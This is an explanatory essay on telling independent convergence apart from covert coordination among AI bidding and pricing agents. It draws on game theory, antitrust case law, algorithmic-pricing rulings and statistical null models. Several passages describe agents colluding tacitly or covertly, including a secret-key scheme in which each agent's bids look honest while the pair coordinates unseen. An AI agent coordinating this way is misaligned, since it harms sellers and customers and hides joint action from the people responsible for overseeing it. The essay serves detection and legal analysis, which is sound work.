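# Telling independent convergence from covert coordination among AI agents

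## Why agents that never communicate can act alike

Organisations increasingly leave pricing, bidding, hiring and trading to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text, plans a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and repeats. Agents from different organisations operate in the same markets and often behave alike. Some of this similarity is innocent, since two competent programs facing the same facts should reach similar answers. Some of it has the effect of a cartel, even though nobody agreed to form one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

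*Independently deployed agents* are agents that different operators run without arranging for them to act together. *Independent convergence* is similar behavior among such agents when none of them responds or signals to the others. *Covert coordination* is joint action that the people affected or responsible cannot see, whether the agents reach it by adapting to one another or through a hidden signal.

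Two rival firms, A and B, each deploy an agent to bid in the same long series of auctions. In each round, one item goes to the highest bidder, which pays what it bid. The firms have never discussed bidding, and nobody can find a message between the agents. Yet the agents bid high in the same rounds and low in the same rounds. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with nearly the same case, except that it stipulates that both agents run on the same model. An investigator may not know whether A's and B's agents do.

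The seller has reason to care even if neither firm has done anything wrong. Suppose each agent's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two bids are unrelated, the higher one averages 2/3. If they are always identical, the higher one is simply the common bid, which averages 1/2, so the seller receives a quarter less. Each firm's own record of bids looks exactly the same in both situations. (Taking turns to bid high, which sounds like the natural way to cheat a seller, would backfire. As Xu and colleagues point out, two bids that always move in opposite directions give the seller an average of 3/4.)

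### Four explanations for the same bids

The agents may be responding to the same facts. *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) studies auctions in which advertisers compete for one sponsored slot in a chatbot's answer. For example, when a user asks for hiking boots for an October trip to the Alps, every outdoor brand's agent reads the same conversation. If the slot is worth more than usual to one brand, it is probably worth more to the others.

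Agents that see the same facts may still bid differently, depending on how each operator has set up its agent. Sheng and Guo gave LLM bidding agents a brand profile, a conversation and a demand signal that was the same for all brands, and varied their instructions. They then measured the *correlation* of the bids, a number from −1 to +1 that shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. The correlation was +0.78 for agents instructed to judge the conversation and +0.06 for agents instructed to calculate.

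A common response should vary with something outsiders can also observe, such as the season or the text of the conversation. Once the investigator controls for that, the remaining correlation (the *residual correlation*) should be small. This is harder to check when both agents have information that the investigator lacks.

Shared origin is a different matter. A *base model* is the trained model on which an operator builds an agent, and firms A and B may have rented the same one and written different instructions for it. Their agents would then carry the same quirks: the same fondness for round numbers, say, or the same overreaction to the word "urgent". Overlapping training data could do something similar without a common base model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)

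 was an apt title: the models tended to fail on the same questions and in the same direction. Its candidate causes are overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human ratings and similar architecture.

If two agents act alike because they share an origin, their behavior should be similar in ways the facts don't explain, and it should stay similar even if neither can observe the other. But similarity alone is a poor guide to which company supplied the model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of LLM agents in financial markets, reports that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

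The agents may instead adapt to one another. In *tacit coordination*, each agent responds to what the other does, or to what it predicts the other will do, until they act jointly without exchanging messages. If firm A's agent bids low for a few rounds, and firm B's agent follows instead of outbidding it, both may settle at low bids. The evidence to look for is a sequence in which one agent moves, the other reacts, and a departure from the pattern brings a response. The agents can adapt this way only if they meet repeatedly and see something of each other's past bids.

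Finally, agents may be using a hidden signal or channel. In US government auctions of radio spectrum, bidding on many licences stayed open at the same time, and everyone could see the bids. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 2002) describes bidders who told rivals where to bid and where to stay away by putting the market number of a related licence in the last few digits of a bid. An outsider who knows what to look for can read such a code, because the digits serve no purpose in the bid itself.

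Xu and colleagues describe a better-hidden arrangement that leaves no code to read. Two conspiring agents share a secret key. In each round, each agent feeds the key and the round's public data into a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Both agents get the same number and shift their bids according to it. They exchange no messages during the auctions, and each agent's bids, taken alone, look just like those of an honest bidder. Two agents on the same base model can do something similar without a key, since they already compute related quantities from the same data. The bids can therefore look much the same whether the agents are conspiring or their owners simply bought the same model.

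### Focal points

People can choose the same option without talking if that option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling made these *focal points* famous. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband can't simply go where he would like to, because his wife will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

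Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample. When partners could win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When people had to write the same positive number as their partners, two-fifths wrote 1. Uniqueness matters as well as prominence. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked crossroads each chose a different one.

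Focal points also depend on who is choosing. Schelling recalled in Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005) that his sample in the 1950s included many Yale students, who took the train to Grand Central to meet their dates in New York. Later students almost never chose Grand Central. The puzzle came from a road trip on which Schelling and two friends lost one another in San Antonio. Each spent an afternoon separately working out where to meet if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office. They had all given their mothers a list of cities where they would collect mail at the main post office.

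The three people matched partly through coordination and partly because they had the same habits. It is also hard to tell these causes apart in AI agents. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that distinguishes several ways to reach a matching answer. An answer has *primary salience* if it comes to mind when there is no incentive to match anyone. It has *secondary salience* if a player chooses it because others are likely to find it salient. It has *Schelling salience* if some rule singles it out, even if it is not the first answer that comes to mind.

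In their experiment, 16 LLMs and a group of human subjects answered open questions, such as naming a city or a positive number. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In the other, the instructions promised a reward only for matching another subject of the same kind. Two people agreed 14% of the time without an incentive to match and 31% with one. Two independent runs of the same LLM agreed 58% and 72% of the time, respectively. Much of the LLMs' agreement therefore occurred without any incentive to coordinate, though the incentive increased it. The incentive had a much larger effect on some questions. The number 1, for example, made up 5.8% of the LLMs' answers when any positive number would do and 78.8% when they had to match.

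Agents can find a focal point without sharing a model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs of different kinds often coordinate as well as people or better, though they fail on questions that depend on subtle cultural context. The agents' interests don't have to coincide either. In one of Schelling's games, two players get $3 and $2 if both say heads, $2 and $3 if both say tails, and nothing if they don't match. If both choose at random, each gets $1.25 on average, so even the player who gets $2 from heads does better by going along with it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which tests separate copies of one model that share no memory and can't communicate, gives a similar example. Both agents pick option A and receive 3 and 2, while the standard randomising solution would give them 1.2 each.

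Suppose the agents of firms A and B both bid exactly 500 in every round. Their common base model may tend to produce that number. Both agents may be responding to the number because it appears in the auction listing. Each agent may choose it because the other is likely to, which is tacit coordination. Someone could also have made the number prominent on purpose, as a store manager might put up a sign telling lost couples where to meet. Calling 500 a focal point describes the number but doesn't explain why each agent chose it.

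### How a high price survives without a deal

Rivals who coordinate on a price could also each gain by undercutting it. The standard explanation of how they avoid this is that they are in a *repeated game*, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out this explanation for two firms that sell the same product.

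For example, suppose each unit costs 6 to make, and customers buy 100 units a week from whichever of two firms charges less. If both firms charge 10, they split the market and each makes a profit of 200 a week. If one cuts its price to 9.99, it gets every customer and makes 399 that week. The other firm then retaliates, both prices fall to 6, and neither makes a profit from then on.

| One firm's profit | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
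| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms keep to 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| The firm undercuts in week 1 | 399 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the end of the second week, the firm that undercut is behind, 399 to 400. Whether this deters a firm from undercutting depends on how much it values later profit. Economists express this as a *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit of money in the next period. Keeping to the high price is worth 200 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 200/(1 − δ), while undercutting by a tiny amount earns almost 400 once. The high price therefore holds if 200/(1 − δ) is at least 400, which means δ must be at least 1/2. With *n* equal firms, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to gain. Three firms need a discount factor of at least 2/3.

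The same logic supports low bids by firms A and B, which are buying. If the item is worth 10 to each, both bid 6, and a coin toss settles the tie, each expects to gain 2 per round. A firm that bid 6.01 would gain 3.99 once, but competition would then push bids up to 10, leaving neither firm any gain.

Ivaldi and colleagues stress that tacit collusion need not involve communication, and whether it legally counts as an agreement is a separate matter. Tacit collusion does require that firms notice cheating, that the punishment outweigh the gain from cheating, and that the firms find it in their interest to punish. In the model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), when two pricing agents discount the future differently, the less patient one has more reason to undercut, and the high price is harder to sustain. Two agents on the same base model may well be equally patient, so shared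 origin could make tacit coordination easier, and an investigator might find both shared origin and tacit coordination in the same case.

The threat of punishment can support many different prices, and as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, economic theory offers little guidance on which one an industry will settle on. Focal points help to fill this gap. Schelling suggested that price leadership, in which one firm moves and the others follow, relies on the same kind of unambiguous signal as his meeting puzzles. He also proposed that the prospect of future dealings enforces cooperation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces this idea to his 1956 article, written before game theorists had the tools to prove it.

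### What would tell the explanations apart

Calling the bids of A and B suspiciously similar implies a comparison with a *null model*, a statistical description of how alike the agents would be if they acted independently. Agreement beyond what the null model predicts is *excess agreement*. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that a finding of too much agreement depends both on the null model and on which AI models and questions the researcher includes. For example, if the null model ignores the season, two sellers of winter boots will appear to be colluding. If it treats the habits of a common base model as normal, agreement caused by that shared origin will not count as excess.

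A *screen* is a statistical test that an investigator runs on many agents or firms to choose which cases to examine more closely. It produces a *false positive* when it flags an independent agent or pair as coordinating, and a *false negative* when it misses one that is coordinating. Raising the threshold for suspicion reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

High prices alone do not show whether agents are colluding. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) compares simulated markets in which learning agents' bids all ended up *supracompetitive*, meaning above the level that competing sellers would reach. Two of the markets showed signs of tacit collusion, mixed with market power from the network's layout. In another, agents were not punished for deviating, and market power was the more plausible cause of the high bids.

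Evidence therefore helps distinguish these explanations only if it fits some better than others. Bids from A and B that rise and fall together fit all four. But if A's agent changes its bid for a reason peculiar to firm A, and B's agent follows one round later, adaptation and signalling both explain this well, while a common fact and a common model explain it badly. If the agents match in a single auction, with none before or after it, fear of retaliation cannot be the reason. If the bids still move together after firm B switches to another base model, a common base model is no longer a good explanation, though overlapping training data still could be.

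## What antitrust law requires to be shown

Courts have long had to decide among the same explanations for the conduct of human managers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Judges read those words as requiring an *agreement*, which the Supreme Court has described as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. If the owners of firms A and B agree to hold down their bids, they break the law even if the plan fails.

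US law generally allows A and B to settle on low bids if they do so only by watching each other. Lawyers call this *conscious parallelism*, which is much the same as tacit coordination. The law therefore treats tacit coordination like a common response to the same facts, although the seller may lose as much as it would to a cartel. Showing that two agents are coordinating is not enough to show that anyone violated Section 1.

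### Why parallel conduct is not enough

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a suburban Baltimore cinema asked the major film distributors for first-run films, and all of them refused. Each had reasons to refuse regardless of what the others did. The cinema would draw far fewer people than the downtown theaters, and those theaters would pay less for a film that was also showing nearby. The jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court held that parallel conduct is admissible as circumstantial evidence of an agreement but does not by itself prove one.

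*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) held that, to get to trial, a plaintiff alleging conspiracy needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. American television makers had accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss in the United States, to drive them out and raise prices later. The alleged plan made little economic sense, since it meant certain losses for years in exchange for monopoly profits that might never come. The low prices also had an obvious innocent explanation, because firms cut prices to win customers.

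In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court applied similar reasoning to the complaint that opens a lawsuit. The regional telephone companies left over from the old Bell monopoly had mostly stayed out of one another's territories, and customers inferred that they had agreed not to compete. The Court reasoned that a former monopolist may well prefer to stay in its own territory and expect its neighbors to do the same. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough.

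A civil complaint has to make an agreement plausible. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that an agreement is more likely than not, and in a criminal case the prosecutor has to prove one beyond reasonable doubt. The complaint stage matters for AI agents because the operators and their suppliers usually hold the best evidence (the agents' instructions, logs and data sources). Plaintiffs normally get it only through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence that follows if a judge lets the complaint proceed.

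### Plus factors

A *plus factor* is evidence beyond parallel conduct that lets a US court infer an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, a July 2026 ruling on hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, and said other kinds of evidence can count too.

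Motive is the easiest to find. Guests suing the Atlantic City hotels in that case alleged that years of heavy debt and weak cash flow after the 2008 recession gave the hotels a reason to collude, but many honest businesses also have debts.

In this context, conduct is against a firm's interest if it would be irrational in a competitive market. The classic example is *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946). In June 1931, during the Depression and when tobacco leaf was cheap, Reynolds raised the list price of Camels from $6.40 to $6.85 per thousand. Its two main rivals moved to the same price that day. A firm facing competition would have expected to lose customers by raising its price then. The Supreme Court upheld the companies' convictions.

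Signs of a traditional conspiracy include assurances between rivals or a common plan, even if no record of a meeting survives. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. The manager demanded that they make competing cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain later showings. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business, but each knew that the others had received the same demand, and they largely complied. The Court inferred an agreement from the invitation and the conduct that followed. US antitrust agencies have applied this reasoning to software. They argue that signing up with a common pricing vendor can amount to accepting an invitation to act together, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

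A motive to conspire and conduct against self-interest are much weaker evidence of agreement when there are only a few sellers. In the earlier example of two firms charging 10, a firm that declines to undercut its rival seems to act against its own interest, but fear of retaliation explains its choice without any agreement. The Third Circuit has acknowledged in several cases that these two plus factors may do little more than restate that firms in such a market depend on one another.

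In *In re Text Messaging* (2015), the Seventh Circuit considered a case against four US mobile carriers that had raised their prices per message. A T-Mobile manager had called one increase "colusive" [sic] in an internal email. Judge Richard Posner held that even this email was not enough to send the case to trial, because the manager might have meant that the company was following its rivals' prices, which was lawful.

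### The European counterpart

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition and also *concerted practices*. In *ICI v Commission* (1972), a case about dye makers, the European Court of Justice held that firms engage in a concerted practice if they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without reaching an agreement. This definition does not cover tacit coordination that involves no contact between firms. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court held that each firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans.

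The *Woodpulp* judgment (1993) established that parallel conduct alone proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. Wood pulp producers had announced similar prices at nearly the same time, quarter after quarter, and the European Commission concluded that they were colluding. Court-appointed experts found other explanations. Paper makers wanted to know their costs in advance, and news of prices spread quickly through buyers, shared sales agents and the trade press. The Court annulled the Commission's main findings of concerted pricing.

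The test becomes much easier to meet once there is evidence of contact. *Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts and changed the software accordingly. The Court held that the message's existence did not prove that an agency had read it, but that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless it had, for example, publicly distanced itself or complained to the authorities.

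For A and B, the European rule gives much the same result as the American one. If their agents match because both read the auction listing, *Woodpulp* protects them. If the operators knew that a shared supplier had changed the agents to bid less aggressively, and neither objected, *Eturas* suggests that they could be liable even if they never spoke to each other.

### Should tacit coordination be lawful?

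*The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962), by the lawyer and economist Donald Turner, is the best-known defense of the law's contested requirement of an agreement. Turner argued that a firm with few rivals acts rationally when it considers how they will respond, just as it does when it considers costs or demand, so it would be odd to condemn it for doing so. He added that a court that did condemn it would have no workable order to give. The court could hardly tell managers to ignore their rivals, and if it told them to price at cost, it would become a price regulator. Turner concluded that the remedy for such markets was to change their structure.

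In *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969), long before he decided the text-messaging case, Posner disputed the premise about rational behavior. He argued that a small number of sellers does not automatically lead to high prices, because each seller has to choose to restrict output. In his view, a price rise that rivals then follow resembles an offer and its acceptance. He also denied that courts would need to tell firms how to price, because a penalty for tacit collusion would give firms a reason to avoid it, just as they have a reason to avoid a cartel.

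In *Text Messaging*, however, Judge Posner was closer to Turner's view. He asked how a seller in a concentrated market should set its price if the law forbade it to charge the price its rivals also found most profitable.

Louis Kaplow's *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) challenges the idea of agreement itself. Customers lose the same amount however the sellers reached the high price. Explicit deals also work by the same mechanism as tacit collusion, since cartel members can't sue one another for breaking their promises and must rely on the threat of retaliation. Kaplow pointed out that under the present rule, the most favorable conditions for collusion can perversely help the defense, because the easier it is for firms to coordinate without talking, the less reason a court has to infer that they talked. Two bidding agents on the same base model would fit this pattern rather well.

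Kaplow would therefore penalize coordinated pricing directly, which requires courts to recognize it. The simulated electricity markets with high bids but no punishment illustrate why this is hard. The disagreement with Turner is now mostly about whether courts can identify coordinated prices well enough to deter them without penalizing sellers whose prices are high for other reasons.

Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) addresses part of this problem by proposing to prohibit pricing algorithms that reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Courts have to look for the communication that produced a human manager's plan to punish price cuts, because the plan itself exists only in the manager's head. With a pricing program, investigators could examine the plan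 directly by reading the code or by feeding the program invented price histories and observing how it responds. The proposal also answers Turner's objection about remedies, because a court can order a firm to change its program.

An investigator can give a pricing program a history in which a rival has cut its price from 10 to 9. If the program drops to 8.99, it may simply be competing. If it drops to 6, stays there for several weeks at no profit and then returns to 10, that looks like punishment. Many programs would fall somewhere in between, and a rule strict enough to catch them all would also forbid ordinary price matching. An LLM agent is even harder to inspect, because its strategy depends on the base model, the operator's instructions and whatever it has recently read. A tester can still run it thousands of times on invented histories, which nobody can do with a human manager. Statistical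 audits of real prices don't allow this control over what the agent sees.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two US appeals courts have considered whether rival hotels break Section 1 by using the same pricing software. Both cases concern Cendyn, which acquired the software's developer, Rainmaker, in 2019. The main product takes a continuous feed of each hotel's prices and occupancy and recommends room rates. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a complaint about Atlantic City casino-hotels.

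Differences between the complaints explain much of the result in the later ruling, although Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents that ruling as a break with the earlier one.

| What the guests alleged | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the hotels adopted the software | Between 2004 and about 2014 | Between 2004 and 2018 |
| How often users accepted its prices | 90% of the time, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% of the time |
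| How a hotel could depart from them | Staff needed override permissions | Staff needed override permissions, which Cendyn said were for extreme circumstances, and Cendyn scored hotels on their use |
| Use of one hotel's confidential data in another's recommendations | No such allegation | Yes, continuously |
| Agreement among the hotels themselves | Claim abandoned on appeal | The central claim |

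The confidential data and the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another separated the cases. Neither the 90% figure nor the long period over which the hotels signed up can explain the difference.

In a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier or customer (the hub) and have an agreement among themselves (the rim). By the time the appeals court ruled, the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had such an agreement. They still claimed that the hotels' separate software licenses, taken together, had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a license to receive advice doesn't stop a hotel from competing. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same researcher that guests like to sleep late, all of them may charge for late checkout and still compete for one another's customers.

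The panel said in a footnote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. It also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control of its prices. The full court declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. Critics object to the panel's treatment of the licenses. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, argued in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even where it raises prices.

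In the Atlantic City case, the trial judge dismissed the complaint partly because, as in the Las Vegas case, it did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Third Circuit found it enough that the complaint alleged the software processed each hotel's non-public data "along with" similar data from competitors. The court reasoned that demanding more detail would require guests to explain how proprietary software works before they had any right to examine it.

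Pooling lets the software set prices for several rivals jointly. It is also hard to explain as independent conduct, since a hotel that means to compete has little reason to let its rivals benefit from data on its current vacancies and rates. The plaintiffs also alleged that every hotel knew the others were supplying such data and receiving recommendations based on it. This shared knowledge provided the rim, much as the list of addressees did in *Interstate Circuit*.

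The guests also pointed to prices and occupancy. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' collective occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for keeping rates up while rooms stood empty.

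That goes too far, because in a market with few hotels, fear of a price war could have the same effect, as the court had explained a few paragraphs earlier. Each hotel might also have learned separately from the software that it had been charging too little. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar shift, from filling rooms to maximizing profit, and saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm making that shift independently. Hard Rock, one of the Atlantic City hotels, showed no clear price trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. The case for an agreement rests much more on the pooled data and the mutual knowledge than on the prices.

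These are all still allegations. The Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how the software works, and the guests face a higher burden at the next stage. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department official Daniel Glad stressed the same limit in September 2026 and advised companies to find out what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether anyone pools competitors' non-public information.

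### When agents share only a public base model

Suppose that A and B rent the same publicly available base model and write their own instructions. The supplier keeps their data separate, and the two operators have never communicated. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, raised a similar case with the Third Circuit, asking whether gas stations collude if they use the same pricing formulas in Excel. The judges answered that spreadsheets don't gather rivals' secrets and turn them into prices that each rival trusts the others to follow. They preferred a comparison from the former antitrust official Maureen Ohlhausen, who asked whether a man named Bob could collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and tell them all what to charge.

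A base model is more like Excel than like Bob in this respect, but unlike a spreadsheet, it supplies judgment as well as arithmetic. Two operators who each ask it for a sensible bid may get the same answer without having chosen the same formula, which weakens several plus factors as evidence of agreement.

*Acting against one's interest* is still useful evidence, but an investigator has to interpret it differently for LLM agents. When a human-run firm repeatedly passes up profitable items that it could win with a slightly higher bid, a court can usually assume that management wanted to make money and ask what made restraint worthwhile. If A's LLM agent does the same, it may just be bad at bidding, and B's agent may be bad at it in the same way. It would help to see how A's agent bids against a rival that never reacts. If it is just as restrained there, fear of retaliation is a poor explanation.

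*A sudden break with past practice* counted against the Atlantic City hotels. But if the supplier updates the base model, A's and B's agents may both change their behavior on the same day. Investigators therefore need the dates of model updates. A simultaneous change with no update, no new instructions and no common news would be much more suspicious.

*Motive* adds little. Both operators want profit, but so does every business, and an instruction to maximize it only states that aim. An instruction to avoid price wars or keep rivals' margins healthy would carry more weight, because it concerns the relationship between competitors. A court can examine the intentions of the person who wrote it.

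*Exchange of private information* remains the most useful evidence when the bidders are AI agents. A shared model could explain why both agents tend to bid round numbers, but it can't easily explain why A's agent lowers its bid whenever B's warehouse is full, if only B should know that. An investigator would still need to rule out a public clue, such as B's discounts. This test would miss agents that coordinate with a secret key, as in the scheme of Xu and colleagues, because the key can determine both bids without revealing either firm's private information.

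Meetings, assurances and a conscious commitment to a common scheme all require people, or at least messages between agents, so the natural place to look for an agreement is the operators' choice of model. Suppose B's managers choose a model because they know that A uses it and that it rarely undercuts copies of itself. That is evidence of intent but not yet of an agreement, because conscious parallelism allows a firm to copy its rival's tools. If A had publicly invited rivals to adopt the model for this reason, the case would begin to resemble *Interstate Circuit*. Neither hotel ruling settles whether two programs can make an agreement without their owners' knowledge.

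### Rules that rely less on proving agreement

Some legislators have tried to ease this requirement. California amended its main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, effective January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The data need not be confidential, so an agent built on a widely rented model could qualify even if the only competitor data it uses is rivals' published prices.

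Using such an algorithm is not in itself illegal. The statute prohibits using it as part of a conspiracy, and separately prohibits coercing someone else into adopting its recommendations. The coercion rule does not require an agreement between competitors, but it would not apply to A and B if each chose its agent freely.

The larger change may be procedural. A complaint under the Cartwright Act now only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) describes such facts as generally necessary in federal court. That overstates the difference from the Third Circuit, whose judges asked only for a plausible agreement. Still, the California rule prevents state judges from applying the *Matsushita* standard at the pleading stage.

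An earlier draft of the bill, before the California Legislature in March 2025, would have banned pricing algorithms that used non-public competitor data or were trained on it. The ban could have covered a base model whose supplier had trained it on customers' confidential pricing conversations, even if no customer knew about the training. Lawmakers dropped the ban before passing the bill.

New York went further for rented homes. Its law, in force since December 15, 2025, covers software that performs a *coordinating function*. The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) defines this as collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords, processing them, and recommending rents or other terms. Here too, the information need not be secret. A landlord who knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents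 based on these recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement. The state doesn't have to prove that the landlords had any understanding with one another.

The definition expressly includes using the information to train an algorithm. It might cover an LLM that was trained on many landlords' listings and then advises landlords on rents, but it is unclear whether copying listings from the web counts as collecting prices from the landlords.

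RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, challenged the law as a restriction on speech. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision against landlords who follow the recommendations. Devlin's (2026) *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* explains that the judge treated software's price recommendations as commercial speech, so the state has to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. RealPage is likely to establish that the state can't, though the judge called it a "close call". The injunction doesn't cover the separate ban on knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete. In October the state's attorney general asked the court to reconsider. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposed the request.

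MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) reports that New York had argued that following the recommendations is itself anticompetitive. But the provision also covers a landlord who follows software based entirely on public rents and has no understanding with anyone. The law is easier to enforce when the state doesn't have to prove agreement, but it is then harder to explain why a particular landlord did something wrong.

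European law also has Article 102, which prohibits "one or more" firms from abusing a dominant position. Courts have accepted that several firms can be dominant together without an agreement. In *Airtours v Commission* (2002), a merger case, the EU's General Court asked whether firms could detect and punish departures from a common policy, and whether outside competitors or customers could undo the results. These are essentially the conditions for sustaining a high price in a repeated game.

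Dominance alone is lawful, however, so the Commission must also show abuse. Its September 2026 guidelines on Article 102 developed from a 2024 draft about exclusionary abuses, in which dominant firms shut out competitors. Two agents that keep prices high without excluding anyone do not fit that description. The treaty also prohibits unfair prices, but a case on that basis would require proof that the firms were dominant and the price unfair. Two modest bidders like A and B would probably not be dominant.

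## Estimating how alike independent agents would be

A court will not infer a conspiracy from conduct that firms would plausibly have chosen on their own. To apply this reasoning to the bids of A and B, an investigator needs to know how often independent agents would match. Suppose the two agents make the same choice, a high bid or a low one, in 80% of rounds. If each has a 50% chance of bidding high in any round, independent agents would match about 50% of the time, so 80% is much more than expected. If each has a 99% chance of bidding high, independent agents would match about 98% of the time, so 80% is much less than expected.

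### Chance agreement

Researchers usually use test questions to study agreement between agents, because the right answers are known. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If they are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree in either case, so chance agreement is 68%.

This null model uses only each agent's accuracy and treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and half are hard.

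| Questions | Each agent is right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half | 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Hard half | 65% | 42.25% | 12.25% | 54.5% |
| All | 80% | 66.25% | 6.25% | 72.5% |

The agents are still independent on every question, yet they agree 72.5% of the time. The extra 4.5 points come entirely from differences in difficulty between questions. When both agents have the same chance of success on each question, the extra agreement is twice the variance of that chance across questions. Here the chance is always 0.15 above or below its average, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the extra agreement is 0.045.

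The same calculation works for bids. If A's and B's agents each bid high in 95% of busy-season rounds and 65% of quiet-season rounds, their bids will match 72.5% of the time without any connection between them. An analyst who ignores the season will expect 68% and find 4.5 points of excess agreement.

Frequent shared mistakes may likewise show only that both agents make many mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, then both accept the same false statement at a rate of exactly

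p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models made errors independently, their rate of shared errors would be p₁p₂, the product of their individual error rates. Correlation accounts for the rest. One method used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With this method, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but their rate of shared errors was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). About half of the shared error came from the individual error rates, which pairing models from different families does not fix.

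### What raw error correlations leave out

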